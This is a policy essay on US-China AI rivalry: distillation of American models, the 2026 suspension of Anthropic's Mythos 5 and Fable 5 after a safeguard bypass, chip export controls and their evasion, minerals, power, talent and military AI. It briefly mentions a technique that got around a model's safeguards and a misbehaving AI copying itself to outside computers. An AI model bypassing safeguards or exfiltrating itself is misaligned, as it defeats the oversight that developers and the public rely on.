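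DeepSeek had denied a similar accusation about its earlier R1 model in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data from the web would have included some AI-written text. Distillation is also common and often legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledges, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute in a long-running argument over how to distinguish fraud from standard practice. Anthropic's case is clearest on the fake accounts, which broke its terms regardless of whether training on the answers is legal.

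Anthropic claims that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its figures are not enough to determine how much. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 word fragments, the total would be 32 billion, while a leading model learns from trillions in its main training. That is far too little to replace the main training, but it could still add a great deal in the later stages, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to program or use tools.

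Ordinary security does little against distillation, because a company that sells a model's answers has to give them to customers. Anthropic now looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, shares warnings with other developers and checks some kinds of customers more carefully. It is also trying to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. A company could avoid the problem by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose the revenue that pays for developing the next one.

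### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening. Fortune (2026) also reported the shutdown. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

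The department relied on export controls, which require a licence to send certain technology abroad. These controls can also treat giving a foreigner access to the technology inside the United States as an export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order does not seem to have been a response to theft. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon researchers had found the technique, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details, so the public has mainly Anthropic's account.

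By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic began restoring access around the world, although Mythos 5 went first to American organisations. The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that Washington could bar a company's foreign researchers from their own model overnight. A rule based on nationality would also miss some spies, because Beijing recruits US citizens with family or financial ties to China, according to Harris and Harris.

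### What security and secrecy cost

Strict security slows research. Staff wait for approval to run code and cannot work from home. They may also have to carry large files between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

The more likely theft is, the more slowing is worth accepting to prevent it. In the earlier example with a theft after three months, China ends the year 45 months behind. Suppose instead that security prevents the theft but slows American research from ten times the old pace to nine. Suppose also that China automates its own research after six months and reaches five times the old pace, as it did with the stolen model. China then ends the year 78 months behind. Security would be worthwhile here as long as it slowed American research by less than about 38%. If the theft had only a 50% chance of happening, the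 limit would be about 19%. Both figures assume that the security works perfectly, and nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a laboratory down.

A single company faces a different trade-off, because it can fall behind American competitors while it improves its security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably feared falling behind more than a mild punishment for bad security, though he said he was guessing. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown may hurt one laboratory but help the country if every laboratory accepts it. This is a reason to hold every laboratory to the same security requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises.

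Losing foreign-born researchers could do more harm than waiting for approvals. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If the United States drove them out, many would take their knowledge to competitors, including some in China. The United States made this mistake with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. It stripped him of his security clearance in 1950 and let him leave for China in 1955, where he led the missile programme. Vetting people individually would do less damage than excluding a whole nationality, although it is slower and would still miss some spies.

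Secrecy can also hide safety problems. In a compartmentalised laboratory, fewer people know enough to notice that a model is behaving dangerously, and those who do may have nobody outside to tell. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were already trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Auditors with clearances could inspect the work without publishing it, but only if the laboratories were required to admit them. Strong security also has safety benefits, because many of the barriers that keep spies out would make it harder for a misbehaving AI to copy itself to outside computers.

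Tighter security at American laboratories would make it harder for China to tell what they were building, and China might assume the worst. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would require both countries to show each other some of what they now hide. It would also require them to keep their existing models secure, since a third country or a criminal group that stole the weights could continue working toward superintelligence.

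## Restricting China's access to advanced chips

Even a perfect copy of an American model is of limited use without the chips to run it and develop its successor. The United States therefore tries to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China, mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the list of technology that needs an export licence and decides who gets one.

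### Which chips and machines need a licence

BIS defines the restricted chips by performance, so a company cannot escape the controls by renaming a product. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls start.

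A seller could avoid a threshold based on TPP alone by offering several small chips instead of one large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest class if its performance density is at least 5.92. A lower class covers weaker chips that can still train large AI systems (Mondaq, *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing*, 2023).

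Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. Until November 2026, sellers needed one for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but American law also covers foreign products made with certain American technology.

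The controls on chip-making machines are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. They cover equipment for depositing thin layers of material, cleaning wafers and preparing them for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China. Chinese factories therefore have to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

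### From the first controls to the H200

The controls began in October 2022. The original rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China with slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the connection test in October 2023 with one based on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen.

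Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lower class began. The H20 was weak for training, but it moved data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running trained models.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to more chip-making machines and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added over 140 organisations to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and to export the weights of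 some closed models.

The Trump administration reversed itself several times in 2025. It effectively blocked sales of the H20 to China in April, dropped the Diffusion Rule in May and decided in July to let H20 sales resume. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20.

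BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now considers each application separately. Under its conditions, shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and the exports must not take factory capacity from American orders. The buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

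As the first section described, the Chinese government told Chinese companies to hold off buying the advanced chip that Washington had approved. Its reluctance therefore mattered more at first than the conditions on American sellers.

### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented computing

Smugglers usually buy chips through a front company in a country where the sale looks legitimate, then ship them to China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate shows that smuggling was large, but the number of chips is very uncertain. House Democrats have asked for records of a Singapore investigation into whether Nvidia chips were diverted, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

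A Chinese company could also try to buy chips for a subsidiary abroad. The 2023 rules required a licence for this, but dropping the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether they still did. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a licence is required, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, so it applies wherever the subsidiary is.

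Renting chips was easier. A Malaysian company could buy chips that a Chinese developer was not allowed to buy, keep them in Malaysia and let the developer train a model on them over the internet. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules because the customer received no hardware, software or technology.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, the same day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips that they access remotely. The text lists the uses BIS fears, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms.

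Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take roughly seven and a half months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the two models.

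The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent anyone from quickly training a leading model in one place without a licence. BIS adds together data centres that share work as a single system, but not ones that operate separately, so a Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work for serving customers or running many small experiments.

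The control also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Indonesia starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company two years after buying its chips, the operator needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so must get one by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to continue. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the exporter files a report.

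A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it can add others. It will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and those governments could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this five-country licence. An American cloud company can ship chips to its data centre in Malaysia as long as the supplier reports the buyer, product and quantity to BIS every month. A Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. The exemption therefore gives American companies a commercial advantage, as well as making the chips easier to track. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)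 notes that it does not extend to the worldwide control on data centres, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese developer.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a listed AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show it. The rule may also hurt some friendly countries. For example, chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot get "authorized" status and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

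BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States now has tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, but no dedicated export rule for the model weights those companies might run on them.

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. It had told cloud companies for years that its rules did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over them. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also claims that some earlier rental arrangements already needed a licence, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this claim as contestable.

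The administration was divided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department, according to HeadTopics, and Trump said that same week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Companies can therefore expect the rules to keep changing. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

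Beijing responded the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The spokesperson also warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way".

### Checking where chips are

BIS knows where an exporter says it sent a chip, but usually not where the chip is a year later. It could find out with a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server in Singapore could get a reply from a chip across the city in a millisecond or two, while a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some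 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be made to travel faster.

Location checks can be evaded. Someone who extracted the chip's key could have another device in Singapore reply in its place. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, though its failure to respond would be a reason to inspect. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on controlled chips, and Nvidia later built optional location software for its customers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed back doors in the H20, so mandatory checks could give Beijing another reason to tell companies to buy Chinese chips.

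A more ambitious proposal is to track advanced chips as governments track the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed MAIM, makes this comparison. Each chip would have a known owner and location, sellers would report every transfer, and inspectors would verify the recorded locations. Such a register could also be useful for an agreement that limited both countries' computing power.

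Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, because only a few companies can make the best ones and each chip can be identified electronically. But factories produce millions of chips a year, nearly all for ordinary business, and the chips give off no detectable radiation. A large training site needs enough electricity to be conspicuous, but the 750 H100s at the new threshold would need only about a megawatt and fit in an ordinary building.

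Tracking and location checks would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a developer in Beijing may be remotely using a chip that is verified to be in Malaysia. To detect this, BIS needs to know who the data centre's customers are. Under its new rule, a data centre's refusal to provide that information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

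### How much computing power the controls have cost China

Analysts estimate a country's computing power by multiplying the number of each type of chip it has by that chip's performance. They piece the counts together from sales figures, factory capacity and announcements of new data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) compiled such estimates for 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The survey covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, so the five-to-one ratio is approximate.

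China made far fewer AI chips than it needed in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Huawei's best chip then had about 80% of the H100's performance on paper, so 200,000 would have equalled roughly 160,000 H100s. The central estimate is that smugglers brought almost as many chips into China in 2024.

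In late 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House technology official, estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's planned chip for 2026 was less powerful than its best chip of 2025, while Nvidia's chips kept improving.

Combining that estimate with Nvidia's old sales gives a rough idea of how much computing power the controls have denied China. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other affected countries had provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had still been buying 20% of Nvidia's output in 2025, it would have received four times as much computing power as Huawei could make. The difference, 15% of Nvidia's output, probably overstates China's loss, since Chinese companies also smuggled chips, rented them and bought H20s. China's share might also have fallen without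 the controls as American demand boomed.

These estimates are at least a year old, and Chinese factories have had time to improve. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model on Chinese chips alone. It is harder to make enough chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers at the same time. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could limit chip production even if the factories could make more processors.

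Export licences could shift the balance of computing power between the US and China faster than Huawei's chip production can. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the January rule would let Nvidia sell 500,000 to China. Those chips would provide about three times as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2025 production.

### Do the controls buy enough time?

The case for the controls is stronger if AI takes over AI research, because automated researchers run on chips and need them for experiments. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, China ends the year 60 months of progress behind the United States. If a chip shortage held China to half the US pace, the gap would be 90 months and still growing. That calculation assumes that the pace of research is proportional to computing power, which nobody has established.

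So far the controls have not given the United States a long lead. Chinese models were six to eight months behind in mid-2026, after more than three years of restrictions. But chips take time to reach data centres, companies had stockpiled them, and the controls had large gaps until November. A shortage may also do less to weaken the best Chinese model than to limit how many customers its developer can serve and how many experiments it can run.

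Opponents argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant. A Chinese company that cannot get Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the money and customers to improve. Nvidia also benefits when the world's programmers write software for its chips, and the controls push Chinese programmers to write for other chips instead. Kessler used a version of this argument to defend the H200 decision, saying in a statement from BIS (2026) that selling the chip under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

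Beijing's conduct weakens that argument. It discouraged companies from buying American chips when Washington allowed the sales, so it seems determined to build a domestic chip industry whether or not China can buy American ones. Selling China the chips would then relieve its shortage while Huawei caught up. The argument is stronger against controls on older chips and machines, which Chinese companies can replace sooner and which add less to the American lead.

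The financial cost is clearer. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April 2025 restriction, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. American companies use such revenue to develop their next chips. A chipmaker loses less when demand exceeds supply, because the factory can make chips for other customers, but the H20 was designed for China, so Nvidia's loss was still substantial. The November rule spreads some of the cost to data-centre owners abroad. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns their lenders that licensing delays could affect construction, customer revenue and the value of the collateral.

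The case is strongest for strict controls on the newest chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make them, with enforcement against renting the chips. Such controls probably slow China down but cannot stop it, and the delay is useful only if the United States takes advantage of the extra time. They also give Chinese leaders a reason to think the United States wants to keep China permanently behind, which makes the fear of a decisive advantage more dangerous.

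### Retaliation through critical minerals

China can respond with its own controls because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American factories need. It produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in products such as semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

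Beijing banned exports of all three to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration's new chip restrictions. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it required licences for seven rare earth elements, and it widened those controls in October. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea later that month. Under this pressure, Washington suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. In return, China suspended the minerals ban and the October rare-earth controls for a year.

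After the November 2026 rule, China threatened countermeasures but did not reinstate its ban on critical mineral exports. On 24 November it extended the ban's suspension to 27 January 2027. Ordinary licensing requirements remain, as does a ban on exports to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, had advised restraint in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She argued that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce and that Beijing needed Trump to hold back further chip restrictions.

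The threat of a cut-off limits how far Washington can go until it has other suppliers, and a new mine or refinery can take years. But each cut-off also works against China by giving foreign buyers another reason to invest in alternatives, much as chip controls encourage Chinese companies to do. Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals restrictions by two months, so they could return soon. The pause on the wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, along with the tariff truce. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China the day after Beijing extended the minerals suspension. Both of China's suspensions end before the 17 February deadline for data centres, so Beijing may have to decide what to do about the minerals before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce its rule.

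## Building American chips, power supply and military use of AI

Denying chips to China helps the United States only if American developers can get the chips, electricity and researchers they need, and if the government uses their models. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, covers most of this. It also calls for better protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which would be useful whichever country has the best AI.

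### Making advanced chips at home

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do AI's calculations, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Nvidia designs chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. If a blockade, a war or an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, American data centres would keep running, but their owners could buy few new chips.

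TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. Its first Arizona factory uses a 4 nm process and already contributes to the company's profits, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. KJZZ's *Trump is expected to visit TSMC's Phoenix campus* (2026) reports that TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips at the site. A second Arizona factory should begin mass production at 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after TSMC started 3 nm production in Taiwan. TSMC is also considering a plant in Texas that would make 2 nm chips from 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. TSMC has mass-produced 2 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2025.

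The lag is less serious for AI than it sounds, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips need only a 4 nm process. But Nvidia designed the next generation, Rubin, for 3 nm, so TSMC cannot make it in Arizona until the second factory opens. In 2025, Intel began making chips in Arizona on its own advanced process, starting with laptop processors.

TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in 12 American facilities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible". The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according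 to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

These percentages measure different things. If American companies buy three-quarters of TSMC's most advanced output, 15% of that output would cover a fifth of their demand, or half of Washington's target. Lien made his forecast in January 2026, before TSMC added the last $100 billion to its pledge, but the extra money will probably arrive too late to change it much. Trump was due to speak at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Arizona site on 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). TSMC's first factory there took about three and a half years to go from construction to mass production. At that pace, the fifth phase would reach mass production in mid-2030.

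A processor made in Phoenix still needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a finished AI chip. TSMC has done most of its packaging in Taiwan, although some of its planned American facilities are for this work. The Stimson Center expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future because of its skilled workers and dense network of suppliers. Still, a fifth of the normal supply would be valuable in a crisis, since the government could direct it to the armed forces and leading developers.

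### Electricity and the fight over data centres

A gigawatt can power about 750,000 H100s. By September 2026, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI equates to 618 megawatts (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*).

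The Action Plan is wrong to claim that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s". American power plants generate more than twice as much electricity as they did in the mid-1970s, although output barely grew between 2005 and 2020. The plan's contrast with China's rapid grid expansion is fair, since China now generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. China therefore has plenty of power, but it is short of the advanced chips that American companies can buy. Those companies may have to wait for the power to run them.

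The plan would open federal land to data centres and exempt many of them from lengthy environmental reviews. But the federal government shares control of the grid with the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission across state lines, while the states decide where companies can build and what retail customers pay.

In June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large customers or change them. Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) reports that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. FERC left retail rates and the siting of data centres to the states, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains. In October FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match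 their demand. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory.

PJM then proposed reviewing new power plants and large customers together in a one-year study (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first applicants would get their results around the end of 2028. Some would then have to wait for new power lines.

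The federal government has even less say in Texas, whose main grid has few links to other states and lies largely outside FERC's authority. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to data-centre approvals until regulators had audited every project waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Companies had requested an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), over five times the record demand on the grid. The state's chief utility regulator doesn't expect many of these projects to be built, according to Kern.

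The August pause was narrower than Abbott suggested. The grid operator, ERCOT, said it could refuse connections only to data centres requesting at least 75 megawatts, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A site just below that threshold could run about 55,000 H100s, enough to train GPT-5 in five weeks on Epoch AI's estimate. The pause also did not cover data centres with their own power plants. Abbott closed much of that gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

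Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed its permit reviews later that month, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Outside Texas, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

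The Texas pause has probably had little effect on computing power so far. The environmental agency stopped issuing permits for only about two months, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two Abilene buildings came online around 1 November. A long moratorium would do more damage, and the federal government has no easy way to override one. Voters who worry about their water supply and electricity bills can therefore slow the American build-out even if every federal agency supports it.

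### Researchers from abroad

Training experienced AI researchers takes years, so the fastest way to get more is to recruit from other countries. Recruitment can also weaken a rival such as China by drawing scientists away from its AI developers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

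*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends making it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. But in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. A company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can afford the fee, but many universities and start-ups cannot. The Action Plan's workforce measures are mostly about training electricians, cooling technicians and other people who build data centres.

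The main argument against recruiting more widely is the risk of espionage, which individual vetting could reduce. A high fee does not keep spies out, because a foreign intelligence service can pay it.

### Putting AI to military use

An American lead in AI does little for the armed forces if they use old models. China is only six to eight months behind, so if the Pentagon took eight months to approve each new model, it would be using AI no better than China's newest.

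The Action Plan directed the Pentagon to list the work that AI could automate and to arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. It also called for a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, as DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reported.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The memorandum sets a target of having the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Future contracts must allow "any lawful use", so a developer could not forbid a military application that the law permits. The memorandum also starts seven projects, each due to give its first demonstration within six months. One develops AI agents for work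 ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years".

The military already uses some AI tools. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and identifies objects in real time, according to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Deploying a chatbot for office work is much easier than showing that AI agents can help run a battle, so GenAI.mil provides little evidence about whether the more ambitious projects will work.

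Hegseth calls adoption rates "decisive", and RAND's Mitre makes a similar argument from military history. In 1940 France and its allies had about as many tanks as Germany, some with thicker armour and better guns. Germany won partly because it put radios in its tanks and massed them in divisions that could move quickly. A small lead in AI could matter less than whether soldiers have the data, training and authority to use it. The country with the second-best model could well have the better army, unless superintelligence suddenly produces a wonder weapon.

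Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do what its operators intend. That may be reasonable for drafting reports, where a person can correct mistakes, but it is much harder to defend for choosing targets. Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easier to count than military benefit, so commanders could reward tools that people use often but that don't help them fight.

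A new board can waive the Pentagon's own requirements but not those set by Congress. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the 2026 defence authorisation act imposes binding rules alongside Hegseth's demand for speed.

### Defending critical infrastructure

Even if the US leads in AI, hackers can attack a water plant with a slightly older model. In AISI's hacking tests, models that anyone can download lag the leading ones by four to seven months. Once a new American model can find a flaw, utilities therefore have about that long to fix it before anyone can download a model that finds it too. A power company that needs a year to update its equipment would be exposed for five to eight months.

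Early access to the best models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, can help defenders use this time well. But many utilities run old control systems that they cannot easily shut down for repairs, so they also need staff, replacement equipment and the ability to operate by hand.

The Action Plan emphasises cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, as Ford (2025) notes, and proposes a centre where companies and the government would share warnings about AI-related threats. Such warnings are of little use to a small water utility that has nobody to act on them, and CISA, the federal agency that helps utilities defend themselves, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

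Data centres can destabilise the grid. When the voltage dips, their protective systems may switch them all to backup power at once, leaving the grid with far more electricity than customers are using. About 60 data centres in northern Virginia did this in July 2024 after a fault on a power line, cutting demand by 1,500 megawatts. According to The Vanguard USA, the regional grid operator, PJM, has proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, citing another incident in July 2026. Without such rules, an attacker could use a small fault to cause a much larger disruption.

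### When more capacity makes the country less safe

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, because each chip can run AI workers. They also warn that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Acquiring more chips could therefore invite sabotage even if they are meant for civilian use, because a rival can't easily tell a data centre that serves office workers from one that is automating weapons research. The owner could also switch from one use to the other with the same chips.

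The extra capacity may also extend the American lead less than its supporters expect. The United States had about five times as much AI supercomputer performance as China in Pilz and colleagues' survey, yet its models were only months ahead. Doubling American computing power would make the ratio ten to one, but nothing so far suggests it would double the lead. More chips would help much more if there were automated researchers to run on them. Chinese leaders would then also have the most reason to fear how the chips were being used.

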